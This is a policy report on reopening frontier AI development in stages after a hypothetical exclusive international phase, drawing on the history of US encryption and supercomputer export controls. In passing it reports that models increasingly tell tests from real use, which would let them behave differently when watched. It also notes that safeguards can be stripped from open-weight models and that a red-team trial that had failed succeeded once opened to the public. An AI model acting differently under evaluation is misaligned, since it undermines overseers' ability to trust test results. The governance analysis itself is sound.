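# Reopening frontier AI development in stages after an exclusive international phase

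## What an exclusive international phase would be and what opening it would mean

An exclusive international phase is a period in which only one international body may lawfully develop AI above an agreed limit. This report calls that body the international developer and the limit the reserved capability line. Others could still develop AI below the line. Researchers have proposed such arrangements since at least 2023, mainly because they fear that companies and states racing one another will build a system nobody can control. As of December 2026, no such body exists. The proposals differ considerably on who would belong to it and who would make decisions, and most describe how the phase would begin in far more detail than how it would end.

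### What the line would measure

Most designs set the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Regulators like the measure because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity that inspectors can find. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but they often learn what the model can do only afterwards.

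Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts act on one another. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that users can remove the safeguards from such a model much more easily than from a closed one, and that the developer cannot recall the copies.

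The last term, algorithmic efficiency, is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises as methods and data improve, probably quickly. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the central rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. A fixed compute threshold therefore allows more capable models each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, that dangerous training would move onto small, unmonitored clusters, and that limits on compute would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip ever sufficed. Efficiency may rise more slowly under a cap, because Epoch AI suspects that part of the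 measured gain comes from methods that help mainly in larger training runs, and a cap would limit the size of runs.

### Two designs

The best-known early design comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed a single secure facility, isolated from the internet, as the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block every other training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and would restrict chip exports to states that stayed out. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 had already used twenty times that much, so the limit was below the computation used to train the most capable models of the time. Narrow systems, such as tools that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain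 unrestricted. Members would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expected to arrive first as scientific results.

Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would build stronger models only after succeeding. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

That rule governs MAGIC's own pace. The paper gives no end date for the exclusive phase and no condition under which anyone else could resume work. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss changing the threshold only by lowering it as algorithms become more efficient.

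A companion draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), comes closer to providing an exit. It lets the moratorium end once the new agency has "compelling evidence" that "they" can build and release human-level and superhuman AI without danger. Read literally, "they" are the agency. But the agency might learn to build such a system safely in a sealed facility, and that would be little evidence that a company with ordinary security and pressure from investors could do the same. The agency's monopoly would also depend on its own judgment. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) has the same gap, since it lets MAGIC's researchers and world leaders go ahead once they have affirmative evidence that they can develop powerful systems safely. Both texts include a regulated tier just below the prohibited one, and in the later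 text companies may train there if they first satisfy a regulator that the risk is acceptably low. Raising that tier's upper limit would be one way to open in stages, though Miotti does not propose it.

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill sketched a design based on a different model, the satellite organisation Intelsat, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He offers "Intelsat for AGI" as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Anyone in a member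 country who wanted to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP would need the project's approval, and oversight to confirm that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Unlike MAGIC, this design would let developers outside the project seek permission from the first day.

Votes would be allocated by equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and all countries in good standing (those that refrain from frontier training and from attacks on members) a further 10 per cent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would get no votes. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If companies bought the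 whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, slightly over two thirds, and only the need for the founders' agreement would prevent it from making major decisions alone. The draft treaty in the appendix to MacAskill's note omits that requirement.

The treaty would also be provisional. "Definitive arrangements" would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner, and an expert committee could rule on whether AGI had arrived. This goes further than MAGIC, but it only sets a deadline for negotiation. The clause would not oblige the parties to give up the exclusive right, so they could make the interim monopoly permanent. MacAskill asks for "at least a short-term monopoly", long enough to let the developer slow down at dangerous moments, and would prefer to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

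Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies that would centralise development gradually, starting with a pilot project, then increasing investment and finally absorbing the remaining projects. Nobody has worked out how to reverse that centralisation in comparable detail.

### Three meanings of opening

"Opening" can refer to the right to develop frontier AI, access to finished models, or possession of their weights. An arrangement can grant any one of these without the others.

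The right to develop is permission to train above the line. An authority can withdraw it by forbidding further training runs, but the models a developer has already trained and the knowledge its staff have gained are harder to deal with.

Access means using a model through an application or a programming interface while the model stays on its owner's computers. Bengio and colleagues set out a range of options, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services that let customers adapt a model. With each option, the owner can watch for misuse, correct a fault for all users at once, or switch the service off.

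All of that ends once someone has the weights. A hosting site can take down a published model, which will stop casual users, but anyone determined enough will find another copy.

Granting one of these permissions can also partly grant another. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the smaller model gains much of the stronger one's ability with far less compute. Generous access can therefore help outsiders build, with a training run below the line, a model that would otherwise have required one above it. Publishing weights helps them even more, because the most expensive part of the work is already done and they can improve the model with comparatively little compute. A treaty that kept development exclusive but allowed recent weights to be published would therefore do little to limit what outsiders could build.

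MacAskill's draft handles the three separately, with results he may not have intended. Its list of major decisions includes deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not approving an outside training run or changing the compute threshold. The United States could therefore open the right to develop with its own votes, but would need partners' support to publish a model. As a technical safeguard, where feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole.

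### Conditions for loosening and for ending

The terms for describing the exit from an exclusive phase come from Finke's workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026). When a relaxation condition is met, the parties loosen a restriction by one step; in the case Finke studies, they raise a cap on training compute. When a termination condition is met, the restrictions end altogether. Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation, since raising a cap far enough amounts to abolishing it.

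He then looked for precedents in nine treaties on arms and the environment: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the nuclear non-proliferation and nuclear prohibition treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol, and the Paris Agreement on climate. None includes criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a state can leave before then. START had a fifteen-year term that could be extended, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit but had a similar withdrawal clause, which the United States used to leave in 2002.

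The finding does not show that such criteria are impossible to write. Several of these treaties were meant to be permanent. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did not want biological weapons back once the danger had passed, so they had no reason to define when that would be. An exclusive phase in AI, however, would hold back something that nearly every party wants. The closest parallels in that respect are START and the naval treaty, whose drafters relied on fixed periods and notices of withdrawal.

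Good conditions are hard to write because, as Finke points out, those that best track the real risk are usually the hardest to verify. One of his candidates would require that a capable model yield no harmful output under a fixed amount of well-paid testing. In a trial of this kind that he describes, no tester got a protected system to produce harmful output on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of work. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A treaty body relying on the first result would have certified a safeguard that was about to fail.

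### Gradual steps or a single date

Everyone can tell when a single end date has arrived, and states are used to such clauses. But Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy, because risk does not fall on a schedule. He also points out that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing for a surge.

Reopening in steps lets the parties learn as they go. Suppose they raise the line tenfold and watch for a year. Before deciding on the next tenfold rise, they would find out whether developers report honestly, whether developers' security holds and whether regulators can keep up. Any misjudgment would be limited to one step. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a tenfold rise gives outsiders about as much as one year of better algorithms would have given them anyway. Companies already use a version of this method when they release a model to progressively larger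 groups, which Bengio and colleagues credit with helping to reveal faults before a model is widely available.

However, each step gives interested parties a chance to apply pressure. Finke notes that lobbyists can organise around expiry dates, and a ten-step opening has ten of them. Firms will try to meet the letter of each condition, while anyone who gains from the closure will try to prevent it from being met. He also notes that a condition requiring an absence of AI accidents might tempt somebody to cause one. Restrictions can also outlast the danger, because each step needs a new decision, and a state with a veto or an international developer that enjoys its monopoly can decline to take it.

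The learning argument also has a gap, because good behaviour below the line is weak evidence about systems above it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They also warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable, can add up to a large one. On balance, the case for steps seems strong where a step can be undone, as with access, but much weaker for releasing weights, where even a small mistake is permanent.

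Finke's own recommendation combines the two approaches. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This last provision is important because it means a deadlock would eventually open everything, whereas under MAGIC a deadlock would leave everything closed. MacAskill's draft does not settle which would happen.

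Finke cites Anthony Aguirre's view that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability, in which case an agreement should contain no conditions for relaxing it. Someone could hold this view about superintelligence and still favour opening development below that level, so a staged plan could include a permanent ceiling. The objections to a permanent ban are that it might continue after the risks had been dealt with and that it gives a state that changes its mind little lawful room to leave. Even a permanent ban could be ended, however, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to any treaty to end it at any time if they all consent.

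## How the United States lifted its encryption export controls, 1992 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies needed its approval to sell them abroad. Between 1992 and 2000 the government lifted most of these controls in steps, after years of arguing that strong encryption abroad would protect the communications of terrorists and hostile armies. Banks, software companies and ordinary users all wanted more encryption, and in this respect it resembles AI, while most of Finke's treaties do not.

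The match is imperfect because Americans could develop and use encryption of any strength at home. The law restricted where a product went and gave nobody an exclusive right to make it. In practice, though, the export limit also made strong encryption scarcer at home. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), point out that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that making two versions of a product was complicated and expensive. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in freer exports, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for Congress, gives much the same account.

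### Key length as a limit

The government set its limit by the length of the key in bits, the ones and zeros that make it up. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys one by one until a readable message appears. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so searching for it takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work.

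In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how little protection 56-bit keys gave. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried 88 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The group was a little lucky, because the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) put the average at four and a half days. The same machine could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but it would need roughly 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key. By January 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) and a worldwide team of volunteers were searching 240 billion keys a second, and they found another 56-bit key in under 23 hours.

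As computing became cheaper, products at the fixed legal limit therefore gave less protection each year. The government first allowed easy export of 40-bit products in 1992. *NSA allows encryption*, a news report of the time, estimated that a computer running 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break one message. Diffie and Landau give a lower figure, about a month on a personal computer. In January 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service, a 40-bit key was broken in three and a half hours.

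A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser as algorithms improve, because developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute. A fixed limit on encryption strength would instead have become stricter over time.

### From 40 bits to any length

The first step came on 17 July 1992, when the George H. W. Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association (Reason, *Code Words*, 1992). Products that used approved algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick export approval. Mass-market software that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher the government had adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977, still could not be exported.

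The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried even about encryption that a personal computer could break. Diffie and Landau explain that an agency screening the world's traffic has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Weak encryption would have been a serious obstacle if a few per cent of messages had used it.

The Clinton administration then tried to allow strong encryption while preserving the government's ability to decrypt it. Its Clipper chip of 1993 encrypted telephone calls, but government agencies would hold a spare key. Almost everyone who sent written comments opposed it, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), and it sold poorly. The idea survived as "key recovery", in which a third party holds the spare key and gives it to the authorities when they have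 legal grounds to request it.

The next relaxation depended on key recovery. On 30 December 1996, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's control. A company could export 56-bit products if it submitted a satisfactory plan to build or sell products with key recovery. It had to renew this permission every six months by meeting the plan's milestones, and the arrangement would expire on 31 December 1998. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

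In Finke's terms this was a relaxation condition, with regular checks and an automatic end, but the condition failed. Companies and privacy groups objected to the spare keys, and in 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley called the policy right but its implementation a failure. The government then dropped the condition but kept the relaxation. On the day the arrangement was due to expire, a new rule opened 56-bit exports to companies that had made no promises. Even if the government had kept the condition, the bureau had never planned to recall any products, and the 1996 rule would have let exporters keep supporting the 56-bit products they had sold and sell more under licence to the same customers.

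The new rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December, worked along three lines at once:

- By strength, it allowed most 56-bit products to go anywhere except seven states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria), after a one-time technical review.
- By customer, it allowed keys of any length, including 128 bits and above, for banks, insurers, health bodies and online merchants. American companies could also supply their own foreign subsidiaries.
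- By country, it confined the concessions for foreign customers largely to a list of 46, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). Subsidiaries of American companies could be almost anywhere.

The government had relaxed the controls for banks first. It had eased exports of products built for financial transactions in May 1997, and in September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let banks in specified countries receive general-purpose products of any key length. Banks had an obvious need for the products and a known legal identity. The December rule also limited how customers could use the products. Online merchants could use them to take orders and payments but not for general messaging, and the health category excluded military hospitals and foreign drug manufacturers.

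Once a merchant had the software, an exporter could do little to check whether the merchant kept to those terms. Opening AI by sector therefore looks more workable when a model's owner provides access, which it can monitor and withdraw, than when it hands over the weights.

The three-way scheme lasted barely a year. On 14 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed key length as the main test. After a technical review, a company could export a product of any key length to any private customer outside the seven states. It could start selling to these customers 30 days after submitting a complete application unless the bureau objected. Retail products, meaning widely sold ones that needed little support from the seller, could go to foreign governments too. A programmer could publish source code, the human-readable text of a program, without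 review by sending the bureau a copy or the web address, provided that no one had to pay a fee or royalty for products built from it.

John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, defended the change at the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999). He said the old rules had varied by country, sector, encryption strength and trading partner, and that this complexity led to mistakes and security risks. He had a motive to praise the new policy, since he was denying that it relaxed the controls. But his complaint about complexity is plausible, and it applies to any AI reopening that combines several scales.

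The January 2000 rule did not count equipment for large communications networks as retail, so foreign governments still needed a licence to buy it. Diffie and Landau call the result a clever compromise, because national communication systems are the main target of American interception.

The last step came on 19 October 2000, in a second rule also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). It covered the 15 members of the European Union and eight other countries: Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. For these destinations, the bureau ended the 30-day wait and stopped distinguishing between government and private customers. Companies still had to submit products for review but could ship as soon as they had done so. The main exception was code-breaking equipment.

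### Why the government gave way

Industry mainly argued that customers who could not buy strong encryption from American companies would buy it elsewhere. A 1997 survey by the company Trusted Information Systems, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 products from 35 countries, and at least 167 of those products used strong encryption. Network Associates, an American company, could not legally export its 128-bit program as software but could export it as a printed book, so it arranged for a Swiss firm to rebuild the program from the book.

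These counts probably overstate the competition. Supporters of the controls replied that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than their makers advertised. In 1996 President Clinton also exempted encryption from the legal procedures that would otherwise have required officials to consider foreign availability, on the grounds that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad. Officials could still consider it.

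In December 1998 the United States persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to revise its rules on encryption. Members stopped controlling products with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys of up to 64, but they also ended an exemption that had let them freely export mass-market software with keys of any length. Diffie and Landau describe the agreement as a coup for the Clinton administration, which expected countries with few controls to start imposing them.

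They did not, partly because each member kept discretion over how to apply the rules. Evidence also emerged that Echelon, an American-led interception network, was targeting commercial communications in Europe. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed they needed it. In June 2000 the European Union's governments announced free trade in encryption among themselves and with close partners. The United States announced its matching step within weeks, and the October rule cites the European change as the reason. In December 2000 the Wassenaar members also dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market products.

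Foreign availability thus had its clearest effect when it came from allies' policies. The same pressure could arise under MacAskill's design for AI, which would start with nine founding countries. If a capable country outside the group, or a member with discretion over enforcement, let its companies go ahead, the remaining members would face pressure to match it, whatever they believed about the danger.

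Lobbying helps explain the timing of the largest step. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against the controls. The Economic Strategy Institute estimated that existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. A bill to lift most controls, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, gained 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. Five committees had approved versions of it by July 1999, and in September the White House announced that it would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau argue that by giving in, the administration avoided losing control of the issue to Congress.

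The threat was real but less certain than that account suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that two of the bill's five versions would have permitted strict controls, and Clinton's officials had promised a veto. The bill as first introduced would have barred the Commerce Department from reimposing controls on items it had already released. The administration kept that power by acting through regulation.

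Court rulings had a narrower effect. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, argued that source code was speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but later withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case. Philip Karn lost a similar case over a diskette that held code the government had let him export in a book. Peter Junger, a law professor, lost in 1998 and won on appeal in April 2000, after the rules had changed. So the courts had not settled the question when the government acted. The first draft of the January 2000 rule did not exempt published code. The litigation may well have encouraged the government to add the exemption, which gave it a way to avoid a Supreme Court ruling against it, but companies and privacy groups had also complained about the omission.

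The Defence Department had its own reasons for supporting the new policy. Defence Secretary William Cohen and three other senior officials reported in *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999) that 95 per cent of the department's communications ran over public circuits or used commercial products. If export rules discouraged companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products, the military would have to go without strong encryption or pay for custom products. Hamre maintained that his department had written the first draft of the new policy.

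### Whether anyone first showed that opening was safe

No public document from the period showed that police and intelligence agencies could cope with wider encryption. The closest thing to an assessment was a National Research Council study, requested by Congress and released in 1996. The council's 16 experts, 13 of whom received security clearances, worked on it for 18 months. They concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harms and recommended that the government relax its controls progressively without abolishing them. The administration did not act on the advice at first.

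Administration officials expected harm when they relaxed the controls. Attorney General Janet Reno told reporters in September 1999 that the policy "will mean that more terrorists and criminals will use encryption", though she was "hopeful" that existing legal powers would be enough. Hamre acknowledged that the Defence Department and intelligence agencies would have to develop new tools, which would need significant investment. When a reporter asked whether the agencies could read a terrorist's message if its key was longer than 64 bits, Reno said she thought it would be possible to obtain the evidence but declined to explain how.

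The administration proposed $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence. It sent Congress a bill for this purpose, but no member introduced it in that Congress. The new export rules went ahead without the bill, although Hamre had called all three parts of the strategy essential: better security for government systems, the export rules and stronger tools for law enforcement.

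Under the January 2000 rule, the purpose of the technical reviews was to sort products into the right legal category, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction", so they were not safety tests either. They did give the NSA information about products on the market, which Hamre considered necessary for developing new tools. Between 1996 and 2000, the only condition that addressed the danger itself was the promise of key recovery, which the government abandoned.

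Officials could defend this record by arguing that foreign companies and volunteer programmers were about to supply strong encryption to everyone, so waiting for proof of safety would have cost American companies sales without protecting anyone. An AI authority could credibly make this argument only if equivalent systems were available elsewhere. They should not be available during a well-enforced exclusive phase, so the authority would have time to demand evidence of safety that the United States government never had.

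### What remained after 2000

The opening left a smaller system of controls in place. Companies still had to submit most products for review, report some sales and obtain licences for sensitive sales to foreign governments. The ban on exports to the seven states remained. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government processed 1,749 licence applications for encryption in fiscal 1999 and 1,094 in fiscal 2000. The number fell to 529 in fiscal 2002.

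Reviews became the main form of oversight. The Department of Commerce's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003) records 890 applications covering 1,405 products in fiscal 2001, and 915 covering 1,538 products in fiscal 2002. Officials classed 80 per cent of the products as retail in the first year and nearly 75 per cent in the second. In June 2002 they also dropped the reporting requirement for mass-market products with keys over 64 bits that had passed a 30-day review. The department conceded that it could police commercial products more easily than free open-source software.

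The liberalisation of 2000 was soon tested. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks. Diffie and Landau give two reasons: there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks, and the NSA had accepted the liberalisation knowing it would make some traffic unreadable.

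The government still had the legal power to retighten controls, because Congress had never passed the SAFE Act, which would have banned it from doing so. But that power had become less useful. Strong encryption was by then part of ordinary software and online commerce, its source code was public, and America's allies had opened their own markets. A new export rule could have stopped some future sales by American companies but could not have taken strong encryption away from people who already had it.

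### The return of export-grade encryption in 2015

Many servers and browsers still contained code for weak encryption methods after 2000, although there was little reason to keep it. A web browser and a server agree on an encryption method at the start of each secure connection. In the 1990s software makers included "export-grade" methods so that American servers could communicate with the browsers that companies were allowed to sell abroad. These methods used 512-bit keys for the first stage, in which the two computers establish a shared secret. Keys of this type need to be much longer than the ones described above to give the same protection.

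In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited servers' continued support for export-grade encryption. In both, an attacker positioned between a browser and a server altered their opening messages so that the server used a 512-bit export-grade key, even though both computers supported strong encryption. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. FREAK relied on a bug that made some browsers accept a weak key they had not requested, while Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection protocol. The attacks put at risk people who had never knowingly used an export product, including Americans, whom the export rules were supposed to protect.

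A less capable AI model would not endanger users of better ones in this way, so weaker models could still be released first. But the case does count against any opening that requires developers to weaken their security, for example by building a permanent entry point for inspectors into every licensed system. A group of cryptographers made the same objection to key recovery in the 1990s, warning that it would create "a new and vulnerable path" to the data. An international authority that required such an entry point during a transition would need to set a date for removing it and check that developers had removed it.

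## How the export limit on computer performance was raised

The Commerce Department bureau that controlled encryption exports also limited the speed of the computers that American companies could sell abroad without a licence. The government had to raise this limit much more often than the one on key length. In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

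Officials mainly worried about weapons, because a fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that with such simulations, a country that has data from real tests needs fewer further tests, or none, and so can hide its progress.

### What the limit measured

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers by their composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A manufacturer calculated the maximum number of operations each processor could perform in a second, which depended mostly on its clock speed. A formula then combined the ratings of all the processors in the machine. Intel's Itanium chip rated 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them rated about 190,000, slightly less than 32 times as much.

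GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explains that the rating indicated raw speed, not how fast a machine would do a particular job. It left out how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory and how well the parts of the machine were connected. Experts who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 covered much of Latin America, Asia, Africa, and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 consisted of 50 countries that officials considered risky, including China, Russia, India and Israel. At first, civilian buyers in Tier 3 could get faster machines than military buyers. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

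The table shows the speeds above which exporters needed a licence. Its sources are McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and government rules, including those in the Federal Register (1999) and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The limit had been 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994.

| Announced | Tier 2 (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers | Official reason |
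|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | A Stanford University study judged such computers widely available and uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from early 2000) | Rapid evolution of computer technology |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August 2000) | Continuing technological advance |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Wide commercial availability of computers up to 28,000 MTOPS |
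| January 2001 | No limit (merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 | Rapid advances in computing capability |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 | Expected wide availability of 32-processor servers |

Exporters who applied for a licence usually got one. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. So the limit mostly determined whether officials would examine a sale.

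### Why ordinary computers kept passing the limit

According to GAO, officials based the August 2000 limit on industry forecasts. The fastest mass-market chip then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS chip within months and expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. Officials set the limit just above the rating of that computer, at 28,000 MTOPS, and described it in the Federal Register (2000) as "a realistic and enforceable control level".

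A limit chosen this way had to be raised with each new generation of machines, or it would have covered more and more ordinary products. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules, exporting many of them to civilian buyers in China would have required a licence.

Faster chips explain only part of the increase. The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold between July 1999 and January 2002, doubling about every six months. But the Itanium chip used to set the 2002 limit was rated only slightly higher than the chip officials had expected in autumn 2000. Most of the rise from 28,000 to 190,000 came from basing the limit on a 32-processor machine instead of an eight-processor one. That choice was a policy decision, although officials presented the increases as a response to technology.

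### Clusters of permitted computers

The limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could purchase many permitted computers and link them. This technique, called clustering, divides a large calculation into parts that the computers work on at the same time. According to GAO, clusters built from ordinary components had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. Clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers, and some of the software was free online. An Indian computing centre on the American list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes advertised its own cluster design. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

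Clusters were poorly suited to calculations that cannot be split into parts, and they might be too slow for battlefield systems. The Livermore analysts estimated that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Without a manufacturer's software, staff also had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, though this mattered less in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour.

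The government never settled how much these drawbacks mattered. In an October 2001 study, the Defence Department concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines and did not justify removing controls from all fast computers. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of cases, and that America's own weapons laboratories were moving to them. Both views could be true if the limit meant more time and labour for determined buyers but denied them few uses. A limit that applies separately to each machine, or to each AI training run, therefore needs a rule for combinations.

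### Congress and the waiting period

In 1997 Congress took back part of the decision. Under the 1996 rules, an exporter could ship a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country without a licence. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the centre where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, and a Chinese military institute acquired a Sun Microsystems computer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), Congress added new controls to the annual defence act after reports of such cases, and President Clinton signed it despite two earlier veto threats. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* describes the measure, which the project had proposed, as the first "roll-back" of this kind in recent history.

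Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but the new level would take effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it. The administration had wanted 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for exports, predicted that the "absurdity" of the provision would soon become obvious.

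The law gave Congress time to react to an increase but no vote on it, so Congress could block one only by passing another law. It blocked none of the increases in the table. The waiting period applied only to the notification level, and the president could raise the licensing limit for civilian buyers immediately. In July 1999 he raised that limit to 12,300 MTOPS, but exporters still had to give notice of computers above 2,000 MTOPS until early 2000.

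Notification levels became obsolete almost as soon as they took effect. A level of 12,500 began on 14 August 2000, and 16 days later the president sent Congress a report proposing 28,000. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, but only for later proposals, so the 28,000 level did not begin until 26 February 2001. The next level, 85,000, was subject to the shorter wait and replaced it 22 days later, on 20 March, according to the Commerce Department notice *High Performance Computer Export*.

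The 60-day version remains in Title 50 (War and National Defense) of the U.S. Code. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against a proposal to repeal the law.

### Whether anyone assessed the risk

The law required each report to cover three subjects: whether other countries could supply computers with performance between the old and new limits, all the military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the reports mainly addressed the first subject, and did so poorly. It had already concluded that the Stanford study behind the 1996 limits lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. In testimony in 2000, GAO noted that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms the government had relied on in 1999.

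The August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit. Defence Department officials based that part of the report on a 1998 study because they lacked the resources for a new one. The 1998 study stated that it could not establish which countries could use the computers for which purposes.

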